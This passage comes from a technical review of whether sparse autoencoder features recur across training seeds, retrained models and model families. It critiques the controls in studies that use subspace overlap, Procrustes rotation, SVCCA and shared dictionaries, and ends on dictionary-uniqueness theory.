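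One objection is that a large enough subspace always recurs. If r is 768, the subspace is GPT-2's whole activation space, and it captures everything in every run. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of r/d, which for GPT-2 is about 65% when r is 500 and 6.5% when r is 50. A result for a large r therefore means little unless the overlap is well above chance. Gerasimov and colleagues compare their subspaces with random ones in an artificial test, but not in the GPT-2 experiment.

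Greater overlap than random subspaces is not enough evidence of recurrence either, because a network's activations are not spread evenly over all dimensions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces from different domains, such as medicine and sports, in a 5,120-dimensional space. Subspaces linked to a model's persona had an average overlap of 0.513, about 657 times the chance level of 0.00078. But those linked to writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, and those linked to topic reached 0.455. An overlap hundreds of times the chance level may therefore be normal for the network.

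A better control would use the same procedure to build subspaces of the same size from other features. For GPT-2, researchers could test whether one run's unstable features capture another run's unstable features better than an equal number of stable features do. If they don't, the shared subspace may just be the part of activation space that all features lie in.

A further experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues partly addresses this concern. They trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions alone, then applied it to other runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7 on those runs, almost as high as on the run it was trained on. Unstable features must therefore tend to lie in similar parts of the space in different runs. But the classifier only separates them from other features, and directions on the same side of its boundary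 need not span the same subspace.

### An artificial test of the explanation

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data to check whether a shared subspace can make features unstable. They used 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were generic, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight of these directions. They then trained TopK SAEs on these vectors, using several training seeds.

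The SAEs recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 directions in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions less well. Together, however, these latents spanned subspaces that were clearly more similar across runs than random subspaces. The pattern was the same with different numbers of shared dimensions and active directions.

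Rotation within the plane can't explain the low probability by itself. If 20 directions pointed at random around a plane, any other direction in the plane would have about a 99.7% chance of lying within 46 degrees of one of them, close enough to match at 0.7. The learned latents must therefore bunch together in the plane, point partly out of it or go largely unused. The experiment still supports the broader claim that crowding features into a few dimensions makes them hard to recover individually.

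Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 true directions in the artificial data. They selected vectors for which exactly one unstable latent fired, then added that latent's contribution to the reconstruction error. If the SAE has identified all the generic directions correctly, each sum is close to one of the true directions in the plane, so the sums cluster around those directions. But this method requires knowing how many true directions to look for, and fixing the recovered directions in place and retraining the encoder did not improve explained variance.

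According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the artificial test shows that a low-dimensional region can produce unstable features, but not that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

### Curved families of concepts

Days of the week are one example of content that an SAE could divide in many ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the days form a loop. Its activations for temperatures, years and colours also form smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. Moving the activations from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday" changes the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use this arrangement.

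Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that fire together and span the subspace around it. It can shatter the manifold into pieces, each with its own latents. Or it can dilute the manifold across many overlapping latents, with no small group that covers it.

On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. The manifolds shattered with fewer active latents and became diluted with many more. Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE on Llama and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than it had dimensions. When representing calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

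Bhalla and colleagues argue that dictionaries differ between seeds because latents can cover a curve with pieces that start and end in different places, so each run may learn a different but equally valid set. Their argument is geometric; they did not measure whether the same manifolds recur across seeds.

The argument is weaker for a simple loop, because complete failures to match are less likely there than on a manifold in three or more dimensions. If four latents are spaced 90 degrees apart around a circle and another run shifts all four by 45 degrees, each latent still has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with its nearest neighbour in the other run. The latents would count as recurring, even though, on a circle representing the days of the week, one might peak on Wednesday and its match between Wednesday and Thursday.

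Identifying which latents belong to the same manifold is also difficult. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity between directions did not group them correctly. Statistics on which latents fire together, or rarely fire together, worked better.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used firing patterns to test for shared subspaces across seeds. Boltz-1 is a network that predicts protein structures. Jedryszek and Crook studied five latents that respond to particular functional sites, four of them to zinc-binding sites. They confirmed what the latents detect by checking them against known protein sequences and annotations, but none of the five recurred reliably as a single direction.

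For each latent, Jedryszek and Crook selected up to eight latents in each of three runs whose firing correlated most strongly with it. They then calculated the overlap between the subspaces that these groups span:

| Groups compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Random eight-dimensional subspaces | 0.02 |
| Five functional-site latents | 0.13 |
| Latents that failed an interpretability test | 0.23 (median 0.15) |
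| Latents for single amino acids | 0.36 |
| A subspace and a rotated copy of its directions | 1.00 |

The functional-site latents' overlap of 0.13 is higher than that of random subspaces, but latents that failed the interpretability test overlapped at least as much. The 0.13 is therefore no evidence of a shared subspace specific to these sites. The GPT-2 experiment lacks a matched control of this kind.

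The test could have missed a shared subspace. When Jedryszek and Crook matched latents for amino acids by decoder direction, the overlap was 0.85, but it was only 0.36 when they used firing patterns. They also tested only five latents, with one group size and one correlation threshold. Still, the result shows that researchers can't assume a recognisable feature with no matching direction survives as a subspace.

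### Recurring effects without recurring latents

*PhysSAE* reports that a latent's type of effect can be more stable than its direction. It studies networks that solve six physical equations, including those for heat flow and moving waves, with three networks per equation and three SAEs per network. Paired directions from different SAE seeds had an average similarity of 0.35, and only 1% to 2% of latents had a match above 0.7. By chance, the nearest neighbour among 512 directions in this 128-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.27, so the dictionaries had few directions in common.

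The study then looked for latents whose activations followed a known physical quantity, such as the steepness of a wave. It removed each latent's contribution and recorded where the network's solution changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the region of space and time the network covers, compared with 59% for principal components. *PhysSAE* concludes that this localisation is stable even though the latents are not.

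The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The study measures the stability of localisation across retrained base networks, not across SAEs trained on the same network. It reports a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the results it cites in support have spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Those spreads also include differences between physical quantities. The comparison with similarly active control latents is also unclear. By the study's definition, the chosen latents had less concentrated effects than the controls for four equations, yet the study presents the same numbers as a success.

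The L1 penalty offers a simpler explanation for the localisation. The layer under study feeds directly into a linear output, so removing a latent changes the solution at each point by the latent's activation there times a constant. For a network with a single output, a map of the effect is therefore a scaled map of the latent's activation. The penalty pushes every SAE towards latents that fire in limited regions, so localised effects could recur even if the latents in different runs responded to different things.

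A stronger test would keep the base network fixed, choose from each of the three SAEs the latent that best tracks the same physical quantity, and compare the latents' maps point by point. If the maps agreed but the latents' directions did not, the effect would have recurred even though the latent had not.

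## Recurrence across retrained and larger language models

Retraining the base model changes its activation space, so a feature can recur in a different direction. Suppose we rotated every vector that passes between a network's layers and adjusted the surrounding weights to compensate. The network would give the same outputs, but its features would point in new directions. A feature at (1, 0) in one model could similarly be at (0, 1) in a retrained copy, giving a cosine similarity of 0 even though the feature has the same function in both.

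*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports an extreme example in small transformers trained separately on Markov chains, which are sequences where each symbol depends only on the one before. Each model performed the task in a three-dimensional subspace. These subspaces were nearly perpendicular across models, but the calculations inside them had the same eigenvalues.

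Cosine similarity usually cannot be used to compare features across models of different sizes, because their vectors have different numbers of entries. Gemma-2-2B's vectors have 2,304 entries, for example, and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584.

Researchers therefore need a map between the two spaces, or a measure that doesn't require one. In the vision experiments, projected dots provided the map independently of the detector under test. Language models have no equivalent. Researchers can run two models on the same text to pair their activation vectors, but they then have to estimate the map from those pairs. A flexible map can create agreement between unrelated models. With 2,000 tokens and activation vectors of 2,048 entries, for example, a linear map can usually reproduce every target vector exactly, whatever the models have learned. A good fit is therefore evidence only if it also holds on text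 not used to fit the map.

The results also support claims of different strength. The strongest is that individual features recur, so that a latent for one model has a counterpart for the other. A weaker claim is that the overall geometry is similar, for example that features for months lie close together in both models and far from features for emotions. Researchers may also be able to fit one dictionary to several models, even if separately trained SAEs would never have learned the same features. The main methods compare as follows:

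| Method | Main assumption | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlating activations | A shared feature fires on the same text in both models | Individual features recur |
| Rotating one space onto the other | The two spaces have the same shape | The geometry is similar |
| Projecting onto the vocabulary | A feature's role shows in the words it promotes | Individual features promote similar words |
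| Comparing whole spaces | The features are already paired correctly | The geometry is similar |
| Training one dictionary for several models | One set of latents can serve them all | A shared dictionary can be fitted |

### Correlating activations on the same text

The most direct method compares when latents fire rather than their directions, so the two activation spaces don't need to have anything in common. For example, if a latent for one model has activations of 0, 2, 0 and 4 on four tokens, and a latent for another model has activations of 0, 1, 0 and 2 on the same tokens, their correlation is 1.

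Bricken and colleagues (2023) compared the individual SAE features of two one-layer transformers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) applied their method to several families of larger models. For each latent in one SAE, Lan and colleagues found the most correlated latent in the other. They then discarded pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs that mostly responded to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens. They also removed cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, ranging from roughly 10% to 30%.

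This 20% is not a repeatability rate in the usual sense. The correlation threshold of 0.1 is very lenient, which inflates the figure, but a punctuation feature could be left out even if it recurred perfectly. The samples were also small, at 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for most of the Gemma comparisons. A feature that fires 50 times per million tokens would fire only once or twice in such a sample, too few for a meaningful correlation. About a sixth of the paired features in Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M are roughly that rare or rarer.

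The share of pairs that survive also depends heavily on the SAEs. When Lan and colleagues used SAEs they had trained on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived, compared with 20% to 30% for public SAEs, some of which were trained on about 8 billion tokens. A low rate between two models may therefore reflect how the SAEs were trained more than any difference between the models.

Correlated firing can also come from the text itself, since a latent for the word "Monday" can fire on the same tokens even in an untrained network. To check for this, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for Pythia-70m with SAEs for a copy whose weights were random except in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Only about 1% of pairs remained. But these were the less thoroughly trained SAEs, so the 1% should be compared with the 2% to 4% above rather than with the 20%, which makes the gap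 much narrower.

### Rotating one space onto the other

If two models have activation vectors of the same length, researchers can look for the rotation that best lines them up. Let X and Y hold the two models' activation vectors, with one row per token. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that minimises

‖YR − X‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The constraint lets R rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, so it preserves all angles. The solution is R = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ. In the example at the start of this section, R would rotate the second model's space by 90 degrees, moving the feature at (0, 1) to its counterpart at (1, 0).

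In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested recurrence on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained independently from different seeds. An SAE trained on one copy failed on the others. In most layers its explained variance was negative, meaning it did worse than guessing the average activation vector. After a Procrustes rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the layer, and came within 0.025 of what the SAE achieved on its own model.

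McCann concludes that the models have learned the same features in rotated spaces. A control in McCann's summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, weakens that conclusion. The SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so they can evidently reconstruct almost any vectors with the right overall spread, whether or not those vectors contain the features that the latents represent. A rotation that lines up the directions of greatest variance could therefore restore the reconstruction even if the individual features differed. The experiment is good evidence that the models have similar geometry. To show that individual features recur, researchers would also have to rotate one SAE's latents into the other model's space and match them one by one with those of an SAE trained there.

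Puzzlingly, McCann also found that the decoder directions of SAEs for different copies had an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. McCann explains that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated space. But an SAE's decoder has to write its reconstruction into the same space that its encoder reads. If the copies' spaces differ by a random rotation, the decoder directions should differ by that rotation too, and their similarity should be near the chance level of about 0.2. When Lim and colleagues rotated a whole dictionary at random, none of its latents kept a match of 0.7.

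A shared starting point could resolve the puzzle. If the SAEs for all nine copies began with the same random directions and training barely moved most of them, the decoders would match each other regardless of what the base models had learned. Counting how many matched latents share an index number would test this.

McCann also reports that R is statistically indistinguishable from a rotation picked uniformly at random. In a 512-dimensional space, such a rotation should lie at a distance of about √(2 × 512) = 32 from the identity matrix, and the measured average was 31.99. This fits the idea that training has no preferred orientation. But evidence that the models are related has to come from how well the rotated activations fit, because two unrelated sets of activations in random orientations would also have a random-looking best rotation.

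The activation space can even rotate during a single training run. *Features of SAEs are universal* compares two checkpoints from one Pythia-70m training run, saved after 3,000 and 143,000 steps. An SAE trained on one checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.91 on that checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. Applying a rotation raised the second figure to 0.73. The comparison covers one layer of one model, and McCann calls it the most dubious part of the work.

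Rotation also works surprisingly well between models that have learned from completely different text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each trained on a single language, across 36 pairs of languages. It measures how often a vector from one model, once mapped into the other model's space, lands closest to the vector for its translation:

| Map | Correct translations | Squared error |
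|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Linear map with an offset | lower than rotation | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | lower than rotation | 0.456 |

The more flexible maps have smaller fitting errors but recover fewer correct translations. They can stretch some directions more than others, which brings the vectors closer on average but distorts the angles between them. A small fitting error therefore does not reliably indicate that a map preserves meaning. These results concern whole activation vectors, so they are evidence of similar geometry across languages but do not show that any particular SAE feature recurs.

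A linear map with an offset can connect models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions, which a rotation cannot do. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trains two such maps, one in each direction, and uses them to transfer an entire SAE from one language model to another of a different size. Training the new model's SAE from this transferred copy takes less compute than starting from random weights, which suggests that the models share useful directions. Agreement between the old SAE and the new one after training would be weaker evidence, however, because the new one started as a copy of the old.

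### Using the vocabulary as a common reference

If two models split text into the same tokens, researchers can use the vocabulary as a shared set of reference points, without fitting anything to the activations. They can take a direction inside each model, calculate how strongly it points towards each token, and compare the resulting lists of scores.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) compared the weights of two copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, chosen from 25 trained with different seeds. When projected onto the vocabulary, the weights from a given layer of one copy tended to match those from the same layer of the other. Without the projection, the matches looked random. The result shows that layers play similar roles in retrained models, but the paper compares weights rather than features and predates the use of SAEs on language models.

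*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) extends the idea to SAE features in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words over several steps. It takes the 50 features from each model's SAE that are most strongly linked to an attribute such as sentiment. It then scores each feature's decoder direction against the roughly 42,000 tokens that the two models' vocabularies share, and uses these scores to find the feature's best match in the other model. The method works across different architectures and sizes. But features chosen for tracking sentiment will tend to promote similar words in any competent model, so a high similarity doesn't show that they correspond one to one. The method also suits later layers best, because directions there affect the choice of word more directly.

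*Steering Without Breaking* directly compares the decoder directions of two models that use GPT-2's architecture, arguing that their activation spaces are the same. McCann's results suggest that a shared architecture is not enough, since the copies of Pythia-70m have identical architectures but differently oriented spaces. A direct comparison is safe only if the models also share trained weights, as when one is a fine-tuned version of the other.

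### Comparing whole spaces

Lan and colleagues tested whether features are arranged in the same way in different models, even if their directions differ. They applied two geometric measures to the decoder directions of the pairs that remained after filtering.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between features in each model and correlates the ranks. If three features in one model are 3, 4 and 5 units apart, and their partners in another model are 6, 8 and 10 units apart, the correlation is 1 because the distances are in the same order. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions. It then finds the weighted sums of those dimensions that correlate best across the paired features, and averages the correlations. Rotating either space doesn't change either score. SVCCA also allows some stretching,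 which makes it a less strict test than RSA.

As a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs and calculated the scores again. Their results for three comparisons were as follows:

| Models compared | What changed | Pairs kept | SVCCA | SVCCA after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | Fine-tuning | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 11, and Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | Size | 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.009 |
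| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | Version and fine-tuning | 7% | 0.30 | – |

They also compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, and Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B. Middle layers generally resembled other middle layers most, and the first layer showed no significant similarity to any layer. RSA scores were much lower than SVCCA scores. For the Gemma-2 pair in the table, RSA was 0.195, so the finer pattern of distances agrees much less than SVCCA alone suggests.

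The 0.70 score describes the arrangement of the minority of pairs that survived the filters, not the share of features that recur. Filtering out punctuation raised the scores substantially. Individual features can also match without their geometry matching. Lan and colleagues mention that a set of pairs could have an average activation correlation of 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

Similarity between two models also has to be judged against the similarity between two SAEs trained in the same way on one model. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70m and found an average SVCCA score of 0.376 for matching layers, well below the 0.70 between two Gemma models of different sizes. A model can't be less similar to itself than to a different model, so the low score must come from the SAEs, which were trained on only 100 million tokens.

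Lan and colleagues then looked at groups of features that respond to related words:

| Group | Pythia-70m and 160m: features | SVCCA | Shuffled | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B: features | SVCCA | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

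All the differences from the shuffled scores are statistically significant except for countries in the Gemma models, so the geometry of related features seems to carry over between these models. But smaller groups have higher shuffled scores, so the raw scores for different groups are not directly comparable. Emotions may score higher than time in the Pythia models partly because the emotion group has only 24 features to fit.

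### The claim that models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues used similar scores to argue for a much broader claim, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network processes images and the other text. If they are right, features might recur more often between larger models.

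Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they represent. One is the length of their activation vectors. Consider two unrelated networks with vectors of length d₁ and d₂, and calculate the covariance between every entry of one and every entry of the other over n inputs. If the entries are uncorrelated within each network and have a variance of 1, the squared covariances add up on average to

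d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

and not to zero. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score built from such covariances, the chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n. Longer vectors therefore raise the score unless researchers also use more inputs.

The number of layers also affects the score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. The more pairs there are, the higher the best score will be by chance.

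Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that they no longer correspond to those of the other, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. In their experiments with artificial data they did this 200 times. They take the score that only about 5% of shuffled results exceed, τ, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

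If the raw score is 0.60 and τ is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. A raw score below τ becomes 0, and perfect similarity stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. To test for convergence, they calculated how closely each similarity score tracked the performance of the language models:

| Similarity score | Correlation with performance, raw | After calibration |
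|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

SVCCA also lost its upward trend. The score for shared nearest neighbours, however, kept rising with performance. It measures how many of the ten inputs closest to a given input in one network are also among the ten closest in the other, which would be about 1% by chance. Better models are therefore increasingly similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues present their result as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since agreement on the full geometry would imply agreement on neighbours but not the reverse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted their calibration.

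Gröger and colleagues' experiments compare how vision and language models arrange inputs, not the models' SAE features. They don't overturn Lan and colleagues' finding, since that study's score of 0.70 is far above its shuffled score of 0.009. But Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs only after selecting and filtering them. A stricter baseline would shuffle the text first, so that tokens no longer corresponded, and then repeat the selection, the filtering and any search for the best layers. Gröger and colleagues' results remove one reason to expect features to recur more often as models grow.

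### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one SAE on several models at once instead of matching separate SAEs after training. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one numbered list of latents. Latent 500, for example, can have a different direction in each model but should respond to the same thing in all of them.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for vision models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. A randomly chosen model encodes each batch of inputs, and the SAE has to reconstruct every model's activations from that code. This pushes the latents towards information that all the models contain. They say that the method imposes concept alignment during training.

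*SPARC* (2025) goes further by making all the models use the same latents on each input. It adds up the models' codes and keeps the k latents with the highest totals. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each model both shared and private latents. Its loss rewards shared latents for firing together at similar strength across models, and discourages private ones from doing most of the reconstruction. How much counts as shared therefore depends partly on how heavily the researchers weight these loss terms.

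All these methods train for agreement between models, so high agreement is partly a result of the training. Citing it as evidence that the models already had the same features would be circular. A more useful test is to measure how much agreement remains when the training doesn't encourage it.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough controls. The researchers trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents on four language models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers cut the text into stretches that end at the same place for all four and compared the activations at those endpoints. Half the time the four models chose the 128 active latents together, and half the time one model, picked at random, chose them for all four. The SAE also had to reconstruct each model's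 activations from every other model's code. When each model chose its own latents, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs.

As a first control, Ognev and colleagues selected latents separately for each model after training. On a typical piece of text, 59 of the 128 selected latents were the same in all four models. For each latent, they also found the 50 places in the text where it fired most strongly in each model, and counted how many were common to all four. The median was 33.5 with joint selection and 31.5 with separate selection. For *SPARC*, it fell from 34 to 0. Part of that drop occurred because many more of *SPARC*'s latents were active enough to count under separate selection, but it still shows how misleading a score can be when the SAE forces the same latents on every model.

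A separate comparison tested SharedSAE against ordinary SAEs, each trained on one model, with their latents matched afterwards by correlation. SharedSAE's activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of the ordinary SAEs. For a typical pair of models, 37 of the 50 places where a SharedSAE latent activated most strongly were the same in both models, compared with 15 for the matched latents of the ordinary SAEs.

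The 15 is arguably the more interesting number, because these SAEs were not trained to agree and the models come from different developers. If latents fired at unrelated places in the 100,000 that Ognev and colleagues examined, even the best of 32,768 candidates would rarely share more than two of its top 50 places with a given latent. Some individual features therefore seem to recur across model families, although a latent that simply detects a word would also pass this test. Agreement rises to 37 when training aims for it.

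Ognev and colleagues also trained a version without the requirement to reconstruct one model from another's code. In this smaller experiment, the median correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap in the places where latents activated most strongly fell from 20 to 10. The requirement therefore creates some of the agreement. Training also encouraged the remaining 0.70 correlation, because the models still had to use the same latents.

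### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

In a stronger control, Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. When latents were chosen using only the added model, the dictionary explained on average 98% as much variance as that model's own separate SAE. The added model's activations correlated with those of the original models as strongly as if it had been included in training from the start. The method also worked for Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different developer, and for Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of the usual attention layers with a different design.

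The existing latents were frozen, so they can't have adapted to the new model. But the new model's encoder was trained to select the same latents that had been selected for the original models, so the agreement was still a training target. The experiment shows that the new model's activations contain the information needed to predict those latents, and that the latents are enough to reconstruct its activations. An SAE trained on the new model alone might still have divided the same information differently.

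Ognev and colleagues also tried a simpler way of adding a model, which does less to force a match. They fitted a linear map from the left-out Gemma model into the space of one of the original models and used that model's existing encoder. The correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the specially trained encoder, but the explained variance was only 69% of what a separate SAE achieved. The latents' firing patterns seem to carry over more easily than the ability to fully reconstruct the new model's activations.

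The latents' meanings are more consistent across models than their effects. For 88 of 90 selected latents, one description fitted all four models. Ognev and colleagues also scored how well each latent reflects the model's input and how strongly it affects the output, then correlated the scores between models. The correlations averaged 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores. Two models may therefore have a latent for the same concept but use it differently.

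Features that seem unique to one model need particular caution. Ognev and colleagues labelled a latent specific if only one model used it in at least 0.1% of 20,000 sampled places in the text. When they extended the sample to 100,000, only 22% of these latents kept the label, while 36% were shared and 42% no longer reached the threshold in any model. In the larger sample, 10,776 latents reached the threshold in all four models and 1,144 in just one. Another 19,190, more than half of the dictionary, were too rare to reach it in any model, so this measure can't show whether they are shared.

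It's also uncertain whether SharedSAE learns the same shared features when retrained. Three dictionaries trained from different seeds had explained variances within 0.003 of each other for each model. But as with ordinary SAEs, different latents can give equally good reconstructions, so this doesn't show that the features recurred.

### Seeds, sizes and families

The evidence is uneven across the kinds of change. McCann and the BERT experiment changed only the training run, and SharedSAE mainly changed the model family. SharedSAE's four original models each have between about 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the effect of model size. Two other studies deliberately varied model size. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* transferred SAEs between smaller and larger language models, and Lan and colleagues compared models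 within the same family, from 70 to 160 million parameters for Pythia and from 2 to 9 billion for Gemma-2.

Lan and colleagues' comparisons don't isolate the effect of model size. Both Gemma-2 SAEs have 16,384 latents, which is about 7 times the length of the smaller model's activation vectors but under 5 times the length of the larger one's. A feature without a partner in Gemma-2-9B's SAE may therefore still be present in the model.

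A cleaner experiment would train several copies of a model at each of several sizes, fit several SAEs of comparable quality to each copy, and use one matching method throughout. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for a single Llama model shared only 30% of their features, so without several SAEs per copy, a 30% rate between two different Llama models would not be evidence that the models differed. Comparing copies of the same size would show how much recurrence is lost through retraining, and any further drop between sizes could be attributed to the change in size.

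## What repeatability can show without a ground truth

Researchers usually want to know whether a model uses a feature. Finding the feature in every SAE for every copy of the model would not settle this, and nobody has a list of the model's true features to check the feature against.

### Where the comparison with vision fails

Vision researchers have no list of true interest points either. The definition that Schmid and colleagues use covers a speck of dirt on a painting as much as a window corner.

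They didn't need a list because they had a fixed scene, a map between the images that didn't depend on the detector, and a purpose, which was matching images. Matching only requires a program to find the same places again and tell them apart, so a speck of dirt works as well as a corner if it is repeatable and distinctive.

Retraining an SAE also provides a fixed scene and a known map, but here researchers want features that explain what the model does. A direction could recur in every run without helping to explain that.

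Two SAEs that differ only in their seeds learn from the same activations, with the same loss and sparsity setting, so a feature that appears in both could still come from a quirk of any of these. By contrast, two photographs taken from different positions provide different evidence about the same scene, so a corner that appears in both is unlikely to be a quirk of either.

### "It recurs, so it is real"

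The argument from recurrence to reality needs at least three premises:

1. Independent training runs find the same direction.
2. They find it because of what the model has learned, and not because the runs share a starting point or a training recipe.
3. If the model's activations lead every run to a direction, the model uses that direction.

Researchers can match latents across runs to test whether the runs find the same direction, and they can partly test why. Giving each run different starting weights and a different data order rules out two shared causes of a match, and the control with a random GPT-2 suggests that stable features depend largely on what the model has learned. But the runs still share a loss function and a sparsity setting, which can lead them all to the same mistake.

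Inferring what the model uses from its activations is the hardest step to defend, and principal component analysis (PCA) shows why. PCA finds the direction along which the data varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on.

Suppose a model represents France along (1, 0) and wine along (0, 1). The strength of each concept has a variance of 1, and the two strengths have a correlation of 0.5 because the concepts often occur together. The first principal component is then (0.707, 0.707), with a variance of 1.5, and the second is (0.707, −0.707), with a variance of 0.5. PCA returns these directions every time it runs on the same data, apart from their signs, so its repeatability rate is 100%. But neither component matches one of the model's two concepts, because the first mixes France and wine and the second contrasts them.

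Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability of SAEs to a loss function with many local optima, since different training runs can get stuck in different ones. PCA is perfectly repeatable because it has only one solution, provided that no two components capture the same variance. It would be just as repeatable whatever the model's concepts were.

Measuring a direction's contribution doesn't fully solve the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking stable features does more damage than masking unstable ones, but masking leading principal components would also do a lot of damage. Removing the first component lowers explained variance more than removing any other single direction, because it is defined as the direction that explains the most variance.

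A defender of SAEs could reply that PCA ignores sparsity. If France and wine sometimes occur separately, a method that explains each vector with as few directions as possible could use those cases to tell them apart. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, only one sparse dictionary fits the data.

### When only one dictionary fits

Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k directions from a dictionary A, so that x = Af, where the list f has at most k entries that aren't zero. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if two different lists of this kind never produce the same vector:

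Af = Af′ implies f = f′

A set of directions is linearly dependent if at least one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. The condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than 2k.

Take a dictionary with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The last is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so these three directions are linearly dependent and the spark is 3. The dictionary satisfies the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because two lists produce the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), one using only the last direction and the other using the first two.

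Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition makes the dictionary unique if the data contains enough varied examples. If another dictionary B of the same size also reproduces every vector exactly with at most k directions, then A = BPD, so the two dictionaries differ only in the order, scale and signs of their directions. PW-MCC is built on this equivalence.

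The proof is simple for k = 1, where each vector is a multiple of a single direction. If the data includes an example of every direction in A, then for each example B must contain a parallel direction. No direction in B can be parallel to two of these examples, because two directions in A would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. So B has exactly one direction for each direction in A.

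Song and colleagues apply this result to TopK SAEs. They require nearly perfect reconstruction and an encoder that reverses the decoder, so that decoding a k-sparse list and encoding the result gives back the same list. Such an encoder guarantees the spark condition, because if two different k-sparse lists decoded to the same vector, the encoder could return only one of them.

The theorem makes agreement between SAEs more meaningful than agreement between PCA runs. If the activations are sparse sums of a model's features and the theorem's other conditions hold, a dictionary that fits the activations perfectly must consist of those features.

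### Conditions that real activations may break

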